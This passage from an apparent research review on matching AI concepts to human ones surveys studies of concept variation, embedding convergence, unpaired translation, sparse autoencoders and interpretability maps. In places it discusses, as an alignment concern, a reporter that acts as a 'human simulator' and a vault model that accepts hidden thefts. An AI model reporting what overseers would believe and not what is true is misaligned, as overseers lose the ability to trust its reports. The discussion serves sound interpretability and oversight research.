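Some kinds depend even more obviously on people's interests. Another commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists "pest", "roadblock" and "contamination", whose meanings include a judgement of good or bad. A machine could not work out which insects are pests from biology alone, because it would also need to know what people were trying to grow.

### How many concepts of a finch there are

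The studies of containers and colours compare groups of speakers, and an average can hide large differences between individuals. To look for those differences, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each a single animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each question appeared twice, and people also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

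People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. The researchers then sorted the people who had the same word into groups with similar answers. Their statistical model adds a group only if the answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and 13% to 33% for a politician.

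To estimate how many groups a larger sample would contain, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If a sample of n people has S groups, of which f₁ contain one person and f₂ contain two, the basic estimate of the total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

If 90 people fall into ten groups, four with one person and two with two people, the formula gives an estimate of about 14 groups in total. The estimate is higher than ten because a sample with many one-person groups probably missed others. A refined formula gave estimates of up to 50 versions of a concept.

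A second experiment with 1,000 people used adjectives instead of comparisons and found similar numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

People had little idea how much they differed. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when practically nobody else had given the same answer, most thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only for questions on which at least 80% of people agreed.

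Ten people with ten concepts of a finch could still all point to the same bird, because the experiments asked what finches are like, not which animals are finches. A person can think of finches as more like penguins than like whales for several reasons. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement about seals may be about the word "graceful". If people's concepts vary smoothly, as heights do, the number of groups depends on how finely the questions can separate them, and the researchers expect that more questions would reveal more groups. The figures are better evidence that people differ reliably, and don't realise it, than they are for an exact number of versions of each concept.

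### What an AI would have to match

These results make "the human ontology" a reasonable target for objects but a doubtful one for kinds. An AI can learn where one person thinks a bottle ends by asking almost anyone, but to learn which things count as bottles, it needs to know who is using the word.

One way round this is to separate how people see similarities from how they draw boundaries. Malt and colleagues found that speakers of three languages largely agreed about the similarities. If an AI's model contained that information in a usable form, the AI could learn any community's boundaries from examples, as a bilingual person does, and designers wouldn't have to choose a single list of human concepts. But the agreement is between group averages, and the finch experiment suggests that individuals may differ more. An AI trained on everyone's pooled answers might therefore not match any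 actual person.

People also can't easily correct this by checking the result. Someone who tests an AI's concept of "healthy" compares it with their own. If the overconfidence in the finch experiment extends to such words, they will assume that most others agree with them. Collecting answers from many people would reveal the disagreement but wouldn't settle it. In 1893, the US Supreme Court had to choose whether to classify the tomato as a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. It chose "vegetable", following ordinary usage over botany.

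*Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing the same concepts, which would mean that an AI doesn't need to match anyone's concepts exactly either. This is reassuring for everyday requests, which seldom involve unusual objects. When the linguist William Labov varied the height and width of drawings of cups, people disagreed most about the unusual ones. Unusual cups would come up more often if an AI had to make as many cups as it could from a fixed amount of clay. The shapes that need the least clay might well be ones that some people call cups and others call bowls.

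## Experiments comparing the concepts of neural networks with each other and with ours

The proofs don't settle whether trained systems end up with matching concepts anyway. Most tests of this compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. The individual numbers in two networks rarely correspond, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network represents with similar embeddings.

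### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper's main measure is the overlap between lists of neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, one list contains the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it, and a second list contains the ten other captions that a language model places closest to its caption. If three pictures on the first list have their captions on the second, the picture scores 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

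Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar embeddings. Better language models had embeddings more similar to those of vision models, even though they were trained only on text. But the overlap between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

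They expected convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one and tend to prefer simple solutions. They also derived it for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

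This measures how much more often a appears near b than it does in general. In the strawberry image, when one half is red, the chance that the other is red rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so their similarity is log₂(0.82/0.5), or about 0.71 bits. If a text described each half as "red" or "not red", the words would occur together as often as the colours do, and a network trained on the text would learn the same similarity.

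Real pictures and texts don't carry the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Later tests of convergence

Some of the original evidence was an effect of network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with size even for unrelated embeddings. Wider networks have more numbers in which patterns can match by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match.

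Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that each went with the wrong picture, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

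You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the results differ because CKA depends on exact similarities and lists of neighbours don't, not because models agree only about small neighbourhoods. They linked all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links, which span the whole collection, generally increased with the models' ability, even after correction. When they also required the linked items to be about equally far apart in both models, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

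More seriously, ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. The list for a car may contain other vehicles because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but captions about the same make of car in a language model. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the lists grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%.

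Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came closer to the vision models, although on two of the older benchmarks the original trend partly continued. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, their agreement on how to rank the distances between pictures was still 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. They agreed much better about how whole categories relate to one another.

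This is decent evidence that an AI will distinguish cars from dogs, and much weaker evidence that it will draw finer distinctions as people do. Even the coarse agreement may not come from the world alone, because the models learned from overlapping parts of the internet and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that minds and networks develop whatever representations suit their own needs, bodies and surroundings, so systems agree when they face similar constraints. If so, an AI with unusual sensors and tasks would share fewer of our concepts, contrary to what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

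Nearly all of these tests use pictures, video and text. An agent plans with a model of what its actions will do, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether such models converge, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).

### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Wentworth and Lorell proved that some concepts must be translatable, but agents still face the hard problem of working out which words refer to which natural latents. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted something similar with real networks in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates one network's text embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

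1. They took a million short passages embedded by one network and a million different passages embedded by another.
2. Small adapter networks converted both kinds of embedding into a common format, and others converted the common format back into either kind.
3. Further networks learned to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learned to fool them. This gives the translations the right overall distribution, but a translator could achieve that and still send a passage about cricket to the place for a passage about tax.
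4. To prevent this, training penalised any embedding that changed when translated into the other network's format and back.
5. It also penalised translations that changed how similar the passages were to one another.
6. For the test, both networks embedded the same new passages. A translation counted as correct if the closest of up to 8,192 candidates was the embedding of the same passage.

The translators learned from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The table shows how often they found the right match for new texts from that collection and for two unfamiliar kinds of text. The test on tweets had only 800 candidates.

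| Translation | Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to Granite | 95% | 94% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The top row is the least impressive because Stella and GTE were developed from the same earlier network, and their embeddings match perfectly without translation. In the other rows, untranslated embeddings match no better than chance.

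The results on medical records are the most informative, because these records are furthest from the training data. The translator from Granite to GTE could preserve a record's broad subject even when it lost the exact record. It found the right record only 8% of the time, but a disease mentioned in the record was among its ten best guesses 36% of the time, compared with 13% without translation.

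Vec2vec's training was unreliable. For one pair of unrelated networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues averaged over runs instead. They measured the share of candidates that were closer to a translation than the right one was. Random guessing would give 50%, and vec2vec averaged 41%. The share was 0.03% for the simpler linear method from *mini-vec2vec* (2025) and practically zero for Schnaus and colleagues' own method. So the text embeddings shared enough structure to translate between them, but vec2vec often failed to find it.

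These experiments are the closest anyone has come to translating ontologies in practice. Each network has its own internal variables, and nobody supplies a translation between them. Vec2vec's method is much like de Blanc's search for a pair of maps between an agent's old and new models, but it works on embeddings with hundreds of numbers instead of a corridor with five locations, and researchers can check its answers.

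Unpaired translation also has the weakness that kept de Blanc's method from telling a real strawberry from a plastic one. If embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, as in the rotated kitchen, every rotation would fit equally well. The translators succeed, so real text embeddings must be asymmetric enough to determine a match.

The experiments are easier than ontology identification in other ways. All the networks learned from human writing, and both sets of training passages came from the same source. A translator between an AI and a person would also lack the person's side, as Daniel C's proposal does.

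Schnaus and colleagues made the task harder by translating between pictures and text. Their method groups each network's embeddings into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by how they are arranged. It then alternates between pairing individual items and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. After translation, each picture was still closer, on average, to 15% of the captions than to its own. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, the figure was 0.06%. Even so, the translation could be used to sort small photographs into ten classes with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

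A few known pairs helped a great deal. With 20 captioned pictures, the method did as well as or better than most of its rivals did with 1,000. Schnaus and colleagues could also predict fairly well which networks they would be able to align, but only from similarity scores that require matched pairs. Nobody can yet tell from unpaired data alone whether two networks are similar enough to align, and a poor alignment doesn't prove that they are different. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a test in which a single network embedded recordings of two people reading the same sentences. The unaltered embeddings matched every sentence correctly, but after an unpaired aligner adjusted them, about 27% of the candidates were closer than the right one.

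Someone checking an AI would therefore still need some trusted examples, though perhaps very few, and these would have to include the kinds of case that matter.

### Why similar geometry is weaker than shared concepts

Suppose two networks process 1,000 videos from the vault. The diamond is safe in 495, a thief has visibly taken it in another 495, and in the last 10 the thief has hidden the theft behind a screen. Each network represents a video with one number. Network A gives 1 to the safe videos and 0 to every theft. Network B gives 1 to every video that shows a diamond, including the 10 with the screen.

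The networks disagree about whether two videos belong together in only 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2%. For networks that give one number to each item, CKA is the square of the correlation between the numbers, and here CKA is 0.96. That is an excellent match by the usual standards, but an AI that relied on network B to guard the diamond would accept every hidden theft. In a random sample of ordinary videos, hidden thefts would probably be rarer and the score even higher.

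A perfect CKA score doesn't guarantee matching units either. The two agents in the rotated kitchen have a CKA of exactly 1 because rotation leaves every distance unchanged, but their variables stand for different things.

The geometry of a network's embeddings also doesn't determine what the network does with them. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that the internal numbers of a wide enough network can be rearranged without changing its output, in some cases until their geometry is arbitrarily close to that of another network that computes an entirely different function.

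By contrast, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two nearly identical representations almost always supported similar accuracy on a task. The results are compatible, because two networks can hold the same information and use it differently. The test also counted accuracies within 5% of each other as similar, so it would miss the ten hidden thefts.

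A low similarity score between two models' embeddings doesn't show that one of them lacks a concept. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) used the embeddings of eight vision models to make physical measurements from images, and often found similar accuracy despite low similarity. The similarity of two models' embeddings had no detectable relation to how close their accuracies were, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Models can represent the same concept in different ways, much as an AI can know where a diamond is without having a variable for its location.

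### Odd one out

Comparisons with people usually rely on their judgements, because nobody can read off a person's embeddings. In an *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three objects, such as a strawberry, a cherry and a hammer, and picks the one least like the others. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a collection of 4.7 million such judgements by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects.

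Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to language models, including some that also process images. They collected 4.7 million judgements, covering the same number of objects as before, and used them to place each object in a 66-dimensional space, with objects the models tended to keep together close to each other. The arrangement was stable, grouped objects by meaning, and resembled both human conceptual knowledge and patterns of brain activity.

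Few such questions test fine distinctions. If the 1,854 objects fell into 50 equal categories, three objects picked at random would all belong to the same category only about once in 2,700 tries. A model could therefore do very well by representing strawberries as more similar to cherries than to hammers, and still differ from people in how it compares types of hammer.

The judgements are also answers to questions, so a language model might just be predicting what a person would say, like the human simulator in the vault example. That would still require a good model of human concepts, which is useful to know about, but it wouldn't show that the AI uses those concepts for its own predictions.

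Agreement between language models and people varies with the subject. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, but less close on the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better, apparently because its training included images. The later version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn only from language. The weaker agreement on the senses and movement is a reason to expect a system's concepts to depend on the kinds of data it receives as well as on the world.

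### Robins, penguins and the edges of categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined language models' internal representations instead of asking the models questions. It used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. For example, people consider a robin a very typical bird. The researchers took embeddings of the items from more than 40 language models and used a standard algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as people had used.

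They scored each sorting by how much information it shared with the human one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model beat chance, and the average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT, a model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Older methods that learn only from which words occur near each other did about as well as modern models. So broad categories are easy to learn from text, and larger models don't necessarily match people better.

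The models agreed less with people about which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and BERT's was 0.38. Layers that separated the categories best tended to match the typicality ratings less well.

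The typicality result may reflect the measure as much as the models. A network could represent robins as typical birds without placing the word "robin" near the word "bird", and work out typicality only when a question requires it. The study also needed access to the models' embeddings, so it couldn't include closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. Their score is the number of bits needed to specify a category plus the spread of the items within it, and lower is better. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. But the researchers measured the spread in the models' own embeddings, and the sorting algorithm chooses groups to minimise that spread. Human categories would probably score worse even if they were ideal for people. The work on colour names avoided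 this problem by measuring efficiency in a space based on human perception.

When a person asks for a bird, an AI that knows the broad category will usually give them something sensible. Typicality matters more when the AI has a reason to look for unusual examples, as with the cups made from as little clay as possible. These experiments give little assurance about such cases, because agreement was best where the differences between things were largest.

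### Chess concepts that people lacked

All the systems discussed so far learned from people's writing or photographs. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without human supervision and became far stronger than any person. This makes it a better test of whether a system develops concepts that people don't have, and whether people can understand them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract new concepts from AlphaZero, along with positions that illustrate each one. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

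The last step of the argument for ontology identification holds that human concepts fail once an AI learns things we don't know. The AlphaZero result is hopeful because experts could learn some of the things AlphaZero knew about chess that people hadn't known. People's concepts can also change as an AI's develop, so teaching people might reduce part of the mismatch.

The study is only a small step, though, because four of the world's best players are not typical overseers, and it can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts no person could learn. Solving more positions also doesn't prove that a grandmaster has the same concept as the program. Most positions have only a few moves worth considering, and two players can choose the same one for different reasons.

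Chess also avoids the hardest part of an ontology shift, which is losing the concepts that define the goal. AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the board, the pieces and the rules, and nothing AlphaZero discovers can remove the king or change what counts as checkmate. Its new concepts add to the old ones and serve the same goal. De Blanc's agent had its goal stated in terms of atoms, and the theory it learned no longer contained them.

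## Experiments that look for units of meaning inside one network

We can't tell from similar embeddings whether a network divides its information into separate concepts. If it does, a good tool for finding those concepts should return the same ones each time. The tools researchers have tried recover some common concepts fairly reliably, but much of what they find changes with the random seed, the size of the search or the assumptions behind it.

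### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each of its neurons takes a numerical value, called its *activation*. Suppose a network receives photographs of the kitchen, and two of its neurons have the values z₁′ and z₂′ from the rotated kitchen, so each mixes the strawberry's ripeness with the table's height. A *probe* is a small function trained to predict a labelled fact from the activations. A linear probe can only add activations together with fixed weights. Training one on labels for ripeness would produce the right weights, even though no single neuron tracks ripeness.

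With different labels, the probe would find the table's height, or any mixture of height and ripeness, just as easily. It would also find ripeness in a network that never used it.

Researchers test whether a network uses a candidate unit by changing its activations. Suppose the network picks a strawberry whenever its ripeness is above zero. Photograph A shows a strawberry of ripeness 1 on a table of average height, which gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71. Photograph B shows a rotten strawberry of ripeness −1 on a table 3 units above average height, which gives 1.41 and −2.83. The researchers run the network on A but replace A's ripeness with B's, which changes the activations to −0.71 and −0.71 and leaves the table height the same. If the network now rejects the strawberry, it uses that combination of neurons as its measure of ripeness. Copying only the first neuron's value from B would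 give 1.41 and 0.71, which corresponds to a ripeness of 1.5. The network would still pick the strawberry, so the first neuron alone is not the unit.

Both methods need a person to name the concept first.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list of candidate concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations x of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

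x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant. Each f, which researchers call a *feature*, says how strongly its direction is present, and most of the features are zero for any given input. In the standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the features)

where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Some versions simply keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

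The dictionary can have more entries than the network has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent a strawberry as (1, 0), a table as (−0.5, 0.87) and a dog as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it has no single meaning. An autoencoder with three entries could rewrite the activations (−1, 1.73) as twice its "table" entry. This works as long as few things appear at once, because a photograph that showed all three equally strongly would give activations of zero.

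The method also needs things to sometimes appear separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every strawberry in the photographs lay on a table and every table held a strawberry, the method could reconstruct the activations using a single entry for "strawberry on table".

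### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so the simplest test is to train it again from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features in the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once using the directions that detect each feature and once using the directions that write it back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and the *cosine similarity* (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 each time.

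For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the standard penalty were more stable than those that kept the k largest features. Earlier work that used the standard penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2.

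Some of this disagreement may be harmless, as in the rotated kitchen. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the features that change with the seed add little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. It is as if each run found the same plane of ripeness and height but drew the axes at a different angle. A person could then find ripeness in either run, but would have to look at more than one feature.

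Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, comparing dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. The results below are for one common dictionary design on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

| Activations used in training | Both pairings choose the same partner | Also similar enough to count as shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
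| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The middle column is a weak test. In another of their dictionaries, one such pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, but the feature from the small run responded to medical words such as "cancer" and the other responded to mathematical expressions and code. All the small runs still reconstructed the activations almost as well as the full run did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has settled on a particular set of units.

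### What larger dictionaries add

Researchers noticed early on that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grew. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries also add new features and merge old ones. The splitting and merging are evidence against a fixed list of concepts in the network, because with such a list a larger dictionary should keep the entries of a smaller one and add those it had missed.

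They took features one at a time from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 and added them to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated information already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Growing the dictionary from 768 entries to 1,536 produced 657 such features, including one for the phrase "make sure".

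Many of the remaining features were close to several old ones, which suggested that they were combinations of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours "blue square" over separate "blue" and "square" features if the dictionary is large enough.

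Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but its results are good evidence that at least some entries in large dictionaries are not basic units.

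Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest evidence in the other direction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed list of features, called a dictionary, and uses at most K of them at a time. They also assume that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover and that every combination of K features occurs, at strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K features per input, and that any dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least 2K features on some inputs.

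In one example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then have to combine "sidewalktree" with a second word, "nosidewalk", so they would need as many words as someone who uses "tree" and "sidewalk".

The theorem is compatible with the blue square because of the assumption about strengths. An entry for "blue square" contains blueness and squareness in a fixed ratio. If the two vary independently, that entry can't accurately describe a square that is only faintly blue. Whether features vary this freely in real networks is an empirical question.

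Peng and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features. They tested this on two large models that turn text into embeddings, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The overlap for *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most, was usually 0% and never more than 15%.

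Some features that seemed to mix unrelated meanings in a small dictionary separated in a large one. For example, a single feature for mathematical transformations and the *Transformers* films split into different features. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in larger ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text, so at least some splitting may come from allowing too few features to be active.

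This result is better than the one from random seeds, but it covers mostly common features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the entries in the largest dictionary. The test was also easier than Paulo and Belrose's, because a match needed only one pair of similar directions instead of two.

### Features that pass the usual tests

Stability would mean little if an autoencoder reliably found the wrong features. Nobody knows the right features for a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

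When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' prediction, but it also means that an autoencoder may miss rare events. One trained on videos from the vault might learn a feature for a diamond on its stand but none for a screen in front of the camera.

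Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, on how well a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single features identified known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Their features were not meaningless, because their other parts could still adjust during training. But a sensible label for a feature is weak evidence that the network uses that feature as a unit.

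### One small network and 45,000 explanations

Autoencoders may just be a poor tool. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this worry in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether its two on/off inputs differed (XOR).

There are several ways to compute this. A network could check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. It could instead check whether only the first is up, check whether only the second is, and answer yes if either is true. To find out which method the network used, the researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining *circuits* that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical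 operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the lamp and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

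As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several rules at once lowered the number, up to about four rules. This gives some support to Huh and colleagues' argument that few representations can serve many tasks.

Real networks perform very many tasks, so these counts are weak evidence of how many explanations GPT-2 has. However, the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. At the least, the experiments show that complete access to a network may not be enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

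### Finding any algorithm in any network

Researchers can also make the search for groups of neurons more flexible, since a network may spread one variable over many neurons, as with ripeness in the kitchen example.

1. A reversible function, called an *alignment map*, turns the network's activations into a new list of numbers.
2. Researchers assign some of those numbers to a variable in the algorithm they are looking for.
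3. They replace these numbers with their values from a different input.
4. They reverse the map and let the network finish.
5. They count how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Training adjusts the map to make the match as good as possible. Most researchers allow only linear maps, like the one that recovers ripeness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in suitable layers.

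The reason is that if the activations still contain the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variable from them, whether or not the network ever does. After the replacement, the map can produce whatever activations will make the network give the required answer.

In practice, the maps succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one hidden variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to match this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained language models and to small trained models that never learned the task.

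The seventh step of the argument for ontology identification warns against imposing our own units on the model of an AI that learns things we don't know. Here the same problem arises even with an AI that has learned nothing. If researchers look for a variable called "the diamond is in the vault" and allow any map, they may find it in every network they examine, and they would then learn only about the map. Christiano and colleagues' reporter carries the same risk, because with enough capacity it can act as a human simulator.

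The proof's conclusion no longer follows if the maps must be linear, and in these experiments linear maps did well mainly on models that had learned the task. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a large pretrained language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although some small networks do. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have performed part of the task themselves.

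Researchers can also test a map on cases it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. A map that had found a variable the model really used should have kept working. This test can expose a map that has memorised its training cases, but someone must know the right answers to the test cases.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree on the results of every corresponding intervention without this showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Locating the concepts that these variables represent also requires assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables.

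### Scoring decompositions by condensation

All these methods need a reason to prefer one set of units to another. Condensation offers one, because it scores a set of concepts by how much an agent has to read to answer different questions. Kirchner computed this score for GPT-2 and for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Kirchner compared features from sparse autoencoders, principal components and random directions. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept by choosing a threshold, then tagged it with the text positions it correlated with. The score was the number of bits these concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

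The first test used artificial data with eight positions and seven planted concepts. One concept involved all eight positions, two involved four each, and four involved neighbouring pairs. Each was present 15% of the time. The autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score, well ahead of the other methods. Its best threshold marked each concept as present 15% of the time, although the procedure did not specify that figure. The autoencoder also did best on the openings of children's stories, but by a smaller margin. Its leading feature there detected "once upon a time there was a".

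Principal components performed best in a third test, in which GPT-2 read five random words followed by the first one again. The first and last positions shared the identity of the repeated word, which was one of 50 and so took log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, to specify. Each method could use only four yes-or-no concepts. The autoencoder used them for individual words, such as "gym" or "pen", each present about 2% of the time. Four such concepts carry only about 0.6 bits in total. The principal components divided the words into coarse groups, each present about 20% of the time, and four independent groups of that size would carry about 2.9 bits.

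The best method depended on the kind of concept. Autoencoders suit concepts that are rarely present, while a few broad divisions better describe a choice among many options. Someone who used only autoencoders would see 50 separate concepts where the theory of condensation has one.

The scores also depended on Kirchner's decision to use positions in the text as the observables. On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Those passages surely have topics, but a topic can begin at any position, so it doesn't link the third word of a passage to the eighth the way "once upon a time" does.

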